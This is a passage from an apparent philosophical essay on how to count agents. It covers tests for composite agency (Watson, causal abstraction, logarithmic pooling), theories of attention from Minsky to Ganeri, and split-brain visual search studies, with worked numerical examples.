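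Watson judges a whole by its parts' goals rather than its own. A group that starts behaving differently isn't necessarily behaving better, so we need some standard of improvement. Biologists usually use the organism's survival and reproduction, which assumes that the organism is already a unit with its own fitness, but the ancestors of its cells lived alone for most of their history. Watson concedes that he has to assume goals for the parts instead. Once we choose those goals, even arbitrarily, it is an objective question whether one arrangement satisfies them better than another.

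Suppose a cell's goal is to survive and reproduce. Single-celled organisms don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that last for decades on dry land, as the cells of a human body do. So cells meet this goal better in a body than in a disorganised heap. Watson accepts that we might get a different answer if we took organs as the parts and gave them different goals. He also adds up the parts' results, so a body can pass the test even though it sacrifices some of its cells, such as those that die to form the outer layer of the skin.

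Watson describes a computer model of a social network in which good organisation arises without a designer. Each member acts in its own interest, and their conflicts usually leave them stuck in a poor compromise. But the members can also change how much attention they give each relationship, again in their own interest. They then reach compromises that better serve the interests they started with, though their total satisfaction sometimes falls first.

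Watson's explanation is that the network learns from its own past, without anyone having to know what the best arrangement would be. If occasional shocks scramble what everyone is doing, the group settles into one compromise after another. Better compromises tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the group falls into them more often. If choices that occur together also become more strongly linked, the group becomes even more likely to return to good compromises and may find good ones it has never visited.

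Traffic lights are a problem for the test because traffic that obeys them passes, although few people would call it an agent. Drivers who stop at a red light lose a little time, but they get home sooner than if everyone pushed into the junction at once. Watson could reply that engineers imposed the lights, because he tentatively suggests that we might reserve agency for systems whose parts can organise themselves. But drivers who learned to take turns when the lights were broken would still pass. Watson seems to have found something that composite agents have in common, but that some groups have without being agents in any richer sense.

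### Predicting the group as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, don't require the members to benefit. They start with a detailed model of the members and how they respond to one another, then look for a simpler model in which a single rational agent replaces the group. A translation matches changes in the detailed model with changes in the simple one. The group counts as one agent if, for every change *c* that the translation covers:

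probability of each outcome after *c* in the detailed model = its probability after the translated *c* in the simple model

In this exact form, the test has a yes-or-no result. It is stricter than asking whether the simple model fits what the group has done so far, because the model must also predict what the group would do if circumstances changed. To exclude agents with empty goals, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy changes in at least some circumstances, much as Kenton's definition requires.

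Their first example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest and aims only for a high rating, so neither aims to get the reward itself.

Suppose the program must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a garden 80% of the time and to a cellar otherwise, while the right door leads to the garden only 30% of the time. There is a 90% chance of a prize in the garden and a 20% chance of one in the cellar. An accurate critic rates the doors as follows:

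left: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76

right: (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41

The actor goes left, but if someone swaps the chances of a prize in the garden and the cellar, the critic's ratings change to 0.34 and 0.69 and the actor goes right. A single agent that wanted the prize would make the same choices as the actor in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the actor and critic together count as one agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested describing the pair this way but gave no argument for it.

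The proof covers changes to the doors and the prizes, but not tampering with the critic. If somebody made the critic overrate the right-hand door, the actor would choose that door and get fewer prizes. The simple model can't represent this because it has no critic. The pair therefore counts as one agent when we predict how it responds to its surroundings, but we need the detailed model to predict what happens when one of its parts fails.

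A simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them shows how the test can also give a degree. Each country decides how much to pollute. If *q* is a country's pollution and *Q* is the world's, then each of its citizens has a utility of this form:

utility = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

So citizens benefit from some pollution by their own country but suffer from the world's total. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Because every country's choice affects *Q*, Jørgensen and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

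Jørgensen and colleagues then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as taxes or advocacy might, and recorded the resulting pollution. The simple model left out the citizens and treated each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to convert the citizens' new preferences into their country's. They tested it on another 500 sets and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution there would have been without any change.

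The paper tries three ways for a country to choose its level of pollution. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it picks the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides for everyone.

| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
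|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was almost guaranteed. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so a country that maximises the total behaves exactly like one agent. The remaining error comes from estimating the translation. The result for median voting is more informative, because the mathematics did not guarantee that a country following its median voter would behave like one agent with a utility of this form.

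The random dictator's result is harder to interpret. Even the baseline did badly, because pollution depended on which citizen was in charge, and no model could have predicted it accurately without knowing who that was. If the same citizen always decided, her country would pass perfectly, since her utility has the required form. But the prediction would then describe only her, and everyone else's preferences would make no difference. Passing the test therefore shows that a group behaves like an agent, but not that all its members help to make up that agent.

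Whether several agents make up one depends on how they reason as well as on what they want. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents who share a payoff of 2 for one joint choice, 1 for another and 0 if they fail to match. Ana and Ben are in this situation, with the Crown as the choice worth 2. If each makes the best response to what the other is doing, they could settle at either pub. A single agent in control of both would always choose the Crown, so the pair fails the test. But if each chooses a pub on the correct assumption that the other will follow, both go to the Crown and the pair passes.

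Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, a whole is at most a trivial agent if each of its parts follows a fixed rule that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere. Every change in the simple model must correspond to some change in the detailed one, and the simple model must keep all the distinctions in the information to which the parts respond. Ten thermostats with fixed rules, for example, don't together make up an agent.

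The condition about information is necessary because a vague description can make a fixed rule seem to change. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heater when its reading is "cold" but not when it is "cool" or "warm", and our simple model combines "cold" and "cool" into "below target". In a mild autumn, most readings below target are cool, so the heater is usually off. In winter, most are cold, so it is usually on. The thermostat seems to have changed its policy for temperatures below target, but its rule is the same.

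This result limits how agency could build up from one level to the next, because a whole that adapts its policy must have at least one part that adapts too, unless our description of the system leaves out details. It doesn't let us predict which groups of adaptive parts will become agents, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave a fuller theory to later work.

### Whether every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes. The more it favours an outcome, the higher the probability. To combine agents, they take a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities, a method called logarithmic pooling. For two agents with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, which add up to 1:

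pooled probability of an outcome = (*P*₁^*w*₁ × *P*₂^*w*₂) / *Z*

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the two agents give to the outcome, and *Z* is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. The result is another set of probabilities, so the whole is the same type of thing as its parts, as Kulveit wanted.

Each member then judges the group by its own log score, the logarithm of the probability that it gave to whatever happens. It gains from joining if its average score is higher when the pool decides than when it decides alone:

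gain = average of log *P*₁ under the pool − average of log *P*₁ under *P*₁

The test measures how much each member gains, but its result for the group is either yes or no. The members make up a composite agent only if all of them gain.

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing a restaurant. Both usually want Italian food, but Ana's second choice is Thai and Ben's is Indian. Giving them equal weight, we multiply their probabilities for each cuisine, take the square root, and scale the results to add up to 1.

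| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

With natural logarithms, Ana's average score is about −0.375 when she decides alone and −0.360 when the pool decides, a gain of about 0.016 before rounding. Ben gains the same amount because his preferences mirror hers. Since both gain, they make up a composite agent.

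Now suppose that their tastes are less definite.

| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pool | 0.505 | 0.247 | 0.247 |

This time each agent is about 0.017 worse off, so they don't make up a composite agent, even though they still share a favourite and disagree only about second place.

Pooling has two effects on Ana in both cases. It turns some of her Thai meals into Italian ones, which she prefers, and others into Indian ones, which she likes less. We can calculate the two effects separately:

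definite tastes: 0.0445 − 0.0289 = 0.0156

less definite tastes: 0.0026 − 0.0192 = −0.0166

When their tastes are definite, each gives a very low probability to the other's second choice. Multiplying the probabilities makes both second choices rarer, so the pair eats Italian food more often than either would alone. When their tastes are less definite, this effect is too small to make up for the extra Indian meals.

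With only two possible outcomes, no choice of weights can make one member better off without making the other worse off, unless the two already agree exactly. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between Italian and Thai, and Ana gives Italian a probability of 0.9 while Ben gives it 0.7. Pooling these with equal weights gives 0.82, so Ben gains but Ana gets less of what she wants. The pooled probability always falls between the members' own, so if they share a favourite, the one with the stronger preference loses, and if they have opposite favourites, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, there can be groups of any size in which everyone gains.

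They also prove that the members can never all benefit if we pool by averaging, however many outcomes there are. In the first restaurant example, the average of Ana's and Ben's probabilities is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Ana and Ben eat Italian food no more often than before, and each loses about 0.042. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to a random dictatorship, since it gives the same probabilities as drawing lots to decide whose preferences to follow. A random dictator also caused trouble in the simulated countries, but there the trouble was that it made the group hard to predict.

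Some agents are incompatible even under logarithmic pooling, because no matter which weights we choose, at least one of them loses. Conflict can also arise between levels. If Ana consists of sub-agents, she can gain from joining Ben while one of her sub-agents loses. Kulveit wanted a theory to describe this kind of conflict.

The weakest part of the test is its measure of gain. If Ana ate Italian food every time, her average score would be log 0.9, about −0.105, which is much better than she does either alone or with Ben. She could therefore gain more by becoming more decisive than by joining him. Lee and colleagues use the log score because they are studying neural networks, which usually learn by maximising the logarithm of the probability they give to their training data. This is a good reason to use it for networks, but not to think that cells or people benefit in the same way.

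### Sub-agents that are too easy to find

Suppose we start with a single agent and look for agents inside it. Lee and colleagues prove that we can factor any agent into as many sub-agents as we like, all different from one another and from the whole. For example, imagine a diner who chooses Italian, Thai and Indian food with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. We can describe him as an equal-weight pool of these two sub-agents:

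| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Pool | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

We could have chosen almost any other probabilities for the first sub-agent and worked out a second to match. So the fact that we can split the diner this way is no evidence that part of the diner prefers Thai food, just as a Markov blanket around two cells in a row is no evidence that they form a unit. Lee and colleagues say that the components in their theory need not correspond to anything we could identify inside a trained network.

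Requiring every sub-agent to gain excludes many of these splits, including this one, in which the sub-agent that prefers Thai food loses about 0.17. We could also restrict what counts as a sub-agent. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports Ngo's suggestion that a part is a sub-agent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. A column of probabilities can't do that, but a part of a brain or a company might.

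Scott Garrabrant defines sub-agents by what they can choose instead of what they want. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) starts from the idea that an agent can freely choose among acts. We can picture a Cartesian frame as a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each state its environment might be in, and the outcome in each cell. Roughly, one agent is a sub-agent of another if its choice helps to settle what the other does. A footballer is a sub-agent of her team, because what the team does depends on her choice and her teammates', and from her point of view the teammates are part of the environment. Some results of the definition are surprising. Someone who has promised not to do something counts as a sub-agent of her earlier self, because she now has only some of the options she had before. Two agents can also be sub-agents of each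 other. If Ana can pick the pub herself or leave it to Ben, she is a sub-agent of the pair. But if she commits to picking, she has exactly the options that the pair has, so the pair is also a sub-agent of Ana. Kulveit thinks that Cartesian frames are better suited to representing actions than beliefs or goals, so they don't meet his third requirement.

### One pair, different verdicts

The three tests can give different results for the same group. If Ana and Ben, with their less definite tastes, choose restaurants by the pooled probabilities, they fail Lee's test, because each is about 0.017 worse off than when choosing alone.

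Yet we can predict the pair perfectly as one agent. As Lee and colleagues point out, logarithmic pooling is equivalent to averaging the members' log scores and treating the result as the utility of a single agent. This agent chooses each cuisine with a probability proportional to *e* raised to that cuisine's utility, so it usually picks what it likes best but sometimes picks something else. If Ana starts to like Thai food less, the average changes, and the single agent's choices change exactly as the pair's do. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for agents that are approximately rational, so if this way of choosing counts as rational, the pair passes their test.

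If a group must be perfectly rational to count as one agent, the pair fails, because a perfectly rational agent would eat Italian food every time. But then Ana and Ben also fail when their tastes are definite, since they still choose something else about 8% of the time. They do pass Lee's test in that case, because both gain. So a group can pass either test and fail the other.

Watson's test depends on what we think Ana and Ben would do if they were not organised. If each would eat alone and follow their own tastes, pooling makes them worse off and the pair fails. But if they would eat together and toss a coin to decide who chooses, each would be about 0.020 worse off than when eating alone. Pooling reduces that loss to 0.017, so the pair narrowly passes.

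The right test depends partly on why we are asking. A restaurant owner who wants to know how a new Thai menu would affect Ana and Ben's choices can treat them as one agent, whether or not they are happy with the arrangement. If Ana is deciding whether to keep eating with Ben, she needs to know whether she gains from it, which she can't learn from even a perfect prediction of where they will eat.

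## How attention is shared out within a mind, and whether it marks out an agent

Ana and Ben can stop deciding together after dinner, but the processes in Ana's head still have to be coordinated, because they share one body. If she is both hungry and tired, she can't go to the kitchen and to bed at the same time, and attention plays a large part in settling which she does. If all the processes that draw on one supply of attention belong to one agent, we could count agents by counting supplies of attention.

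### Processes that compete

Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought that a mind consists of many small processes that do simple jobs. He called them agents, although Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* describes them as "simple mindless elements". In *Conflict*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, a child is playing with blocks. Builder stacks the blocks, Wrecker knocks them down, and they may conflict over whether the tower is high enough. Both belong to Play-with-Blocks, which has beaten Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals for control. These three agents belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

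Minsky assumes that conflicts tend to move upwards. According to the *Glossary of Terms* taken from his book, the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. So if Builder and Wrecker, both subordinates of Play-with-Blocks, stay deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks weakens and the child may pick up a doll instead. This ends the dispute without any process having to understand it. Minsky also describes "B-brains", parts of the brain that connect only to other parts of the brain and can supervise them by recognising patterns in their activity, without understanding the problems they are working on.

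Some of Minsky's managers are simpler still. In *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988), an administrator called Appearance helps us compare quantities. It answers "more" when a process called Tall is active and "less" when one called Thin is active. If both are active, it gives no answer, which leaves the question to other processes.

Appearance follows a fixed rule, so it is an agent only in Minsky's sense. Builder has a better claim to agency because it works towards a tower of a certain height, but a thermostat also works towards a set temperature. Builder would pass Kenton's test if, for example, it changed its method when the blocks became slippery.

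Global workspace theory, introduced by the psychologist Bernard Baars, is mainly a theory of consciousness, but it also describes a competition between subsystems of the brain. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* explains that the theory assumes many specialised subsystems work in parallel, while coherent behaviour requires doing things one after another, so the brain has to select the most relevant information. The subsystems compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to the others.

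*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* simulated this competition in a network of neurons. Very brief stimuli produced only a short pulse in the two areas nearest the input. When a stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, activity spread to higher areas, which sent back signals that amplified it. After this sudden change, which researchers call ignition, neurons representing one object stayed active across many areas, while those representing competing objects were silent.

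In the simulation, the outcome depends on how long the stimulus lasts and whether the higher areas amplify it. Baars's original theory was vaguer. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* objects that it didn't explain what the competition consists of, though later versions added ignition, which experiments can detect.

The competing representations are hardly agents. A group of neurons that represents a face doesn't have the goal of reaching the workspace, just as the louder of two noises doesn't have the goal of drowning out the other. The subsystems that produce the representations have specialised tasks, but that isn't enough to make them agents, since a clock has a specialised task too.

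The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, seem to handle a similar problem when choosing movements. A hungry rat that smells both food and a cat has reason both to approach and to run away. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes the proposal that the basal ganglia are a central switch for such conflicts. Twenty systems that each inhibited all the others directly would need 380 connections, but with a central switch they would need only 40, one in and one out for each system.

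In the model in *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*, patterns of signals from the cortex compete as "action requests", and more active patterns are more urgent requests. The basal ganglia normally inhibit movement, and *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* explains that they select an action by lifting this inhibition for that action alone. *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* proposes instead that they release many actions to different extents, and that the movement we see is a blend of them. No single action would then win, though the actions would still share the same muscles.

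An action request is only a pattern of signals, so it isn't an agent either. The systems that produce these requests are better candidates. The system that regulates the rat's energy tends to restore the same balance after many different disturbances, which is roughly what Dung means by goal-directedness. But it needs the rest of the rat to get food.

### Dividing a shared capacity

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Three processes in a cat bid for one shared capacity. Tracking a mouse bids 2, listening for a dog bids 1, and monitoring an itch bids 0. Each gets a share proportional to the exponential of its bid:

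share = *e*^bid / (sum of *e*^bid for all the processes competing for that capacity)

Tracking the mouse therefore gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%. Now suppose we cut this process off from the other two, so that there are two separate capacities.

| Process | Bid | Share of one capacity | Share after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the mouse | 2 | 67% | 100% of its own capacity |
| Listening for the dog | 1 | 24% | 73% of the other capacity |
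| Monitoring the itch | 0 | 9% | 27% of the other capacity |

The ratio of the dog's share to the itch's is the same before and after the cut, so we couldn't detect the cut by comparing those shares. We have to change the bid for the mouse instead. Before the cut, if the mouse comes closer and its bid rises from 2 to 3, tracking it takes 84% of the shared capacity, and the share for listening for the dog drops from 24% to 11%. After the cut, the same change would leave the dog's share at 73%. The closer mouse might therefore make a cat with one capacity miss the dog, but it wouldn't affect how well a cat with two hears it.

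In a shared pool, a bid's share depends on how it compares with its rivals. *Terms of debate*, a set of consensus definitions for research on visual distraction, similarly defines attentional priority as the probability that a stimulus will receive attention relative to other stimuli. Adding 10 to all three bids would leave the shares unchanged, but multiplying them all by five would give tracking the mouse more than 99%, which is close to the single winner of the workspace. This formula only divides a resource, whereas pooling combined Ana's and Ben's preferences into one set of probabilities.

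### Selecting, prioritising and resolving conflicts

The example so far doesn't identify who is paying attention. The philosopher Wayne Wu thinks it is the agent. *Attention as Selection for Action* begins with what Wu calls the Many-Many Problem. Suppose you see a football and a basketball and could kick either with either leg. You have four possible kicks but can make only one at a time, so you won't kick either ball unless one of them comes to guide one of your legs. Mental actions pose the same problem. To recall the capital of Germany, you have to draw on what you know about Germany rather than France.

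On Wu's account, attending to the football is selecting it to guide a response. Selection alone isn't attention, because a machine that sorts gumballs by size also selects. Wu also denies that we need attention only because our brains have limited capacity. Someone who could process the information for all four kicks at once would still have to select one, because her legs couldn't perform them all.

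Henry presents Wu with a dilemma in *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge*. If attending to the ball is itself an action, it needs an earlier act of attention to guide it, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent seems to have no role in the kick. Henry thinks that a suitably developed version of Wu's account can escape the dilemma. *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, in which Wu summarises part of a later book, suggests one way out by treating attention as part of the action. Selecting the ball then begins the kick, so no separate act has to come before it.

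Involuntary attention is harder to explain. A tune can stick in your head even when you don't want to do anything with it. Wu says that you could still act on it, perhaps by humming along, but he recognises that this isn't enough, since you could also act on many things you are ignoring. So he adds that attention requires actually selecting something to inform a response. *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* objects that he must either deny clear cases in which something captures our attention or count many inattentive episodes as attentive. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu defends only the weaker claim that selecting something for action is sufficient for attending to it, which allows for attention that doesn't guide any action.

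In *Structures of the Mind*, Sebastian Watzl compares a mind to a newspaper. Perceptions, thoughts and feelings are the stories, and attention is the activity of deciding which go on the front page and which go at the back. His account doesn't require attention to guide action. The basic relation between two mental states is that one has at least as much priority as the other. States belong to the same priority system if we can get from any one of them to any other by following these relations.

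Attention could therefore split in two ways. Someone following several moving dots on a screen may give them all top priority, but the dots still belong to one system because everything else ranks below them. A creature could also have two systems with no priority relations between them, like the cat after the cut. Watzl thinks the second kind of split is possible in principle but sees no evidence that it happens.

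Watzl disagrees with Wu about what attention is for. In *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, he argues that attention makes behaviour flexible by combining information about the world with an animal's current needs. A bumblebee distinguishes the colours of flowers more finely when it can expect a lot of nectar, and less finely when a spider is nearby. He thinks earthworms lack attention and always react to the same stimulus in the same way. Steward, by contrast, counts earthworms as agents because their behaviour is so variable. If she is right that they are agents and Watzl is right that they lack attention, counting only creatures that attend would miss some agents.

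Carolyn Dicey Jennings argues that attention shows there is a self that directs it. In *Practical Realism about the Self*, she describes this self as the set of all an organism's interests, meaning its tendencies to seek out and respond to things in particular ways. When two interests conflict, the self weighs all the interests together and favours whichever of the two fits better with the rest. For example, a student torn between her textbook and her phone may turn to the textbook because she also wants to pass the exam and get to bed early.

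Jennings thinks we can see this happening in the brain. When we control our attention, signals from the front of the brain arrive after a delay, which lets activity from a wider area influence them. Slow waves of activity across large regions are stronger than fast local ones, and she proposes that local activity can affect behaviour only at certain points in the slow wave's cycle. In her view, the self is this large-scale pattern in a body that has to act in the world. Experiments have linked controlled attention to slower waves, but someone who denied that there was a self could accept these results, because they are only evidence of how the brain coordinates itself.

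Jennings also appeals to everyday life. We distinguish between a pupil who pays attention and an advertisement that grabs it. At a crossing, we hesitate even if we are sure the driver has seen us, because what happens next is partly up to the driver. The psychologists Wegner and Wheatley found that people who share control with another person can be misled about how much they contributed. Jennings replies that we can be wrong about what the self did without being wrong that it exists. The reply is fair, but the crossing example supports only the claim that the driver decides, not the further claim that something inside the driver does.

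### Attention without an inner executive

Ganeri (2017), in *Attention, Not Self*, argues that attention can perform the functions for which people invoke a self. He draws on Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century Buddhist philosopher who wrote in Pāli. Ganeri (2020), in *PPR Symposium on Attention, Not Self*, explains that he rejects only the idea of the self as a kind of chief executive that issues orders to the rest of the mind. On his view, attention itself directs the mind towards some things and keeps it from being distracted by others. In a test for colour blindness, for example, you find a green number 5 among red blobs by picking out the green and ignoring the red.

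In *Too much attention, too little self*, Jennings asks why Ganeri's account leaves no self. Ganeri describes *citta*, roughly the conscious mind, as a unified system that emerges from its parts, and says that the same thing under another name provides cognitive control. To Jennings, this sounds like a self. Ganeri replies that Buddhists can accept complex emergent systems, but not one that causes things without being caused itself, because they hold that everything depends on something else. He also compares *citta* to a watchman at a crossroads noting who comes into town, which is a passive role.

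But Jennings argues that the self she describes is compatible with every physical event having a sufficient physical cause. If so, she and Ganeri agree more than the titles of their works suggest. Both could accept that the student is one agent whose interests combine to keep her eyes on the textbook, whether or not the system that combines those interests should be called a self.

Ganeri's view raises another difficulty for counting agents by their attention. According to *Jonardon Ganeri's Transcultural Philosophy of Attention* (2025), he thinks attention is "disunified" and has no essence. *Attention: a descriptive taxonomy* compares the word "attention" to "shopping", which is useful even though it covers many different activities. If looking, remembering and choosing what to do each draw on a different capacity, one person has at least three pools of attention, but nobody would call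 her three agents.

### One agent for each pool

The accounts of Watzl, Wu and Jennings all suggest that there is one agent for each shared pool of attention, though none of these philosophers set out to count agents. Watzl comes close. He suggests that a mental state belongs to a person, rather than to one of her subsystems, partly because "it is caught by a single net of priority relations". In Wu's account an agent selects actions for one body, and in Jennings's the self weighs all of its interests together.

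By this criterion, the cat in the example is one agent before the cut and two afterwards, and its three processes are never three agents. Experiments on divided attention could apply the criterion by testing whether giving more attention to one task leaves less for another.

We can treat separate capacities, such as those for looking and remembering, as one pool of attention if they are connected. For example, when you search for your keys, what you remember affects where you look. Watzl similarly says that apparently separate attention systems for different senses or tasks usually affect one another in at least some tasks.

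The criterion doesn't rule out composite agents either. A company's directors each have their own attention, but the items on the board's agenda compete for limited time, and the outcome affects what the company does. If the agenda counts as a pool of attention, the company could be an agent with the directors as sub-agents. Minsky's Play-with-Blocks would not be a separate agent, because it competes with Eat for the same limited attention.

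A classroom shows the difficulty with the criterion. Thirty pupils compete for their teacher's attention, and if she gives more to Ana, she has less for Ben. The pupils seem to share a pool, but nobody thinks this makes them one agent. The obvious explanation is that the attention belongs to the teacher, not the class, but this uses our knowledge of who the agents are to decide what counts as a shared pool. That reasoning is circular, because the pool was supposed to be how we identify the agents.

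The accounts behind the criterion are open to this objection. Wu says that a subject attends, not a part of her brain. He considers someone whose visual system picks out the width of a glass to guide her grip. If only the visual system were attending to the width, he argues, she wouldn't be reaching for the glass in response to how she sees it. She clearly is, so he concludes that the system's selection must count as hers, or be enough for her to attend. This explains how a part's work can belong to the whole, but Wu assumes from the start that the grasp is hers. Watzl likewise builds his priority systems out of a subject's mental states, and writes on the OUPblog that attention is an activity "through which an agent unifies her mental life".

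The best reply is to define a pool without mentioning its owner. Two processes share a pool if they compete to control the same actions, so that strengthening one leaves less control for the other. In the classroom, the teacher's perception of Ana's raised hand competes with her perception of Ben's to control what she says next. Ana and Ben themselves are outside this pool, because their hands affect what she says only through what she sees.

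Each pupil has a separate pool of attention. If we show Ana a funny picture, she will follow the lesson less closely, but Ben, who can't see it, will follow it as closely as before. If we tested everyone in the room, we would find thirty-one pools without knowing beforehand how many people there were. In the same way, we could find out which people share a bank account by seeing whose withdrawals reduce whose balance.

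On this reply, processes belong to one agent because there are trade-offs between them. Watzl's remark about a single net fits this order of explanation. He would probably not accept the definition, since he thinks any attempt to define priority faces counterexamples or is circular. But we can count pools without a complete definition of priority, as long as we can detect when one process takes capacity from another.

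Trade-offs in attention can also occur between people. Suppose Ana and Ben are looking after a baby. If Ana becomes absorbed in her phone, Ben has to watch the baby more closely and has less attention left for his book. This trade-off is weaker and slower than the one between Ana's phone and her own book. We could require a stronger connection before counting attention as one shared pool, but then we would have to decide how strong. Or we could accept that pools, and therefore agents, can be more or less separate. Jennings says something similar about people with divided brains, who she thinks have a single self that is less unified, rather than two selves. In intermediate cases, there may be no exact number of agents.

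Not every pool belongs to an agent, either. Some traffic lights give more green time to whichever road has the longer queue. The queues compete to control the same lights, and more time for one road means less for the others, so the junction has a shared pool by the definition above. If we don't think the junction is an agent, we need some other reason, such as that it has no goals of its own. The criterion can help us find where one agent ends and another begins, but only once we have another way to tell which things are agents.

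## What divided brains, octopuses and bee swarms show about counting agents

The imaginary cat had one pool of attention until we cut its mouse-tracking process off from the other two. Surgeons have made a similar cut in people. The corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres, is the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and cutting it can relieve severe epilepsy that drugs don't control. If each pool of attention belongs to a separate agent, and the operation leaves a patient with two pools, then the operation turns one agent into two.

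### Visual search in split-brain patients

Each hemisphere of the brain gets most of its visual information from the opposite side of the scene. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. When experimenters flash a picture on a split-brain patient's left, she typically says she saw nothing, yet her left hand can pick out the object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand without knowing why.

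Joe also learned to play a guessing game with himself. Experimenters flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed aloud what it was. After each wrong guess, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether to guess higher or lower, until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a single agent might do this if he knew the answer but had trouble putting it into words, although it looks as if two agents were helping each other.

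In 1989, Luck, Hillyard, Mangun and Gazzaniga tested whether the two hemispheres search a display independently. *Interhemispheric integration in visual search* (Shipp, 2011) gives figures from their work with four patients, who had lost all or nearly all of the corpus callosum, and a control group with intact brains. Participants looked for a target made of a red square and a blue square among upside-down copies of it. Each display had two, four or eight items, either all on one side or split evenly between left and right. The researchers measured how much each extra item added to the response time.

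| | All items on one side | Items split between sides |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 49.2 ms per item | 27.8 ms per item |
| Controls | 44.7 ms per item | 39.4 ms per item |

For the patients, going from two items to eight added about 295 milliseconds when the items were all on one side, or 49.2 per extra item, but only about 167 when they were split between the sides, or about 28 per extra item. Two independent searches, each covering half the items, would cut the 49.2 milliseconds to 24.6, fairly close to the actual result. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* describes patients as searching split displays twice as fast as normal observers. On these figures they were only about 1.4 times as fast, and Shipp notes that their responses were still slower overall.

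So each patient seems to have two pools of attention, at least for searching. But the items were twice as crowded when they were all on one side, which may have slowed the search there. Shipp also offers an explanation that needs only one focus of attention. He ran a similar search with six students, spaced the items evenly and included displays with no target. When there was a target, the students scanned 21% faster if the items were on both sides. When there wasn't, the difference was 5% and could easily have been chance.

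Shipp suggests that search has two stages. Each hemisphere compares all the items on its own side at once and gives the promising ones more weight, and then a single focus of attention inspects the candidates one at a time. Splitting the items between the hemispheres leaves the target with fewer rivals in its own hemisphere, so it stands out more. He thinks this could explain the patients' results too. Displays with no target would help to distinguish this account from two separate searches. On Shipp's account, nothing would stand out and splitting the items would not speed up the search, whereas two separate searches should make patients about twice as fast on these displays too. Luck and colleagues reported no such condition.

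Even if patients run two searches, the two differ. *Guided Visual Search* reports that in three patients only the left hemisphere could restrict its search to the relevant part of a display, even when the right hemisphere was faster.

Other kinds of attention stay unified after the operation. Gazzaniga (1987), in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the hemispheres exchange almost nothing about what they perceive, but that attention remains largely integrated. De Haan and colleagues likewise say that cues to attend to a particular place seem to work across both hemispheres, as does the attentional blink, in which spotting one item makes people miss another that follows closely. Such interference is the kind of trade-off that was supposed to reveal a shared pool. The same patient would then have two pools for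 searching and one for most other things, and the criterion gives no way to decide which of them to count.

### Divided sight and unified answers

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues challenged the idea that a divided brain holds two agents. De Haan and colleagues report that Pinto's team tested a patient who matched pictures to one another much better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words much better when they appeared on the right. It made no difference whether the patient answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. On the textbook account, only the left hand should have been able to respond to a picture on the left.

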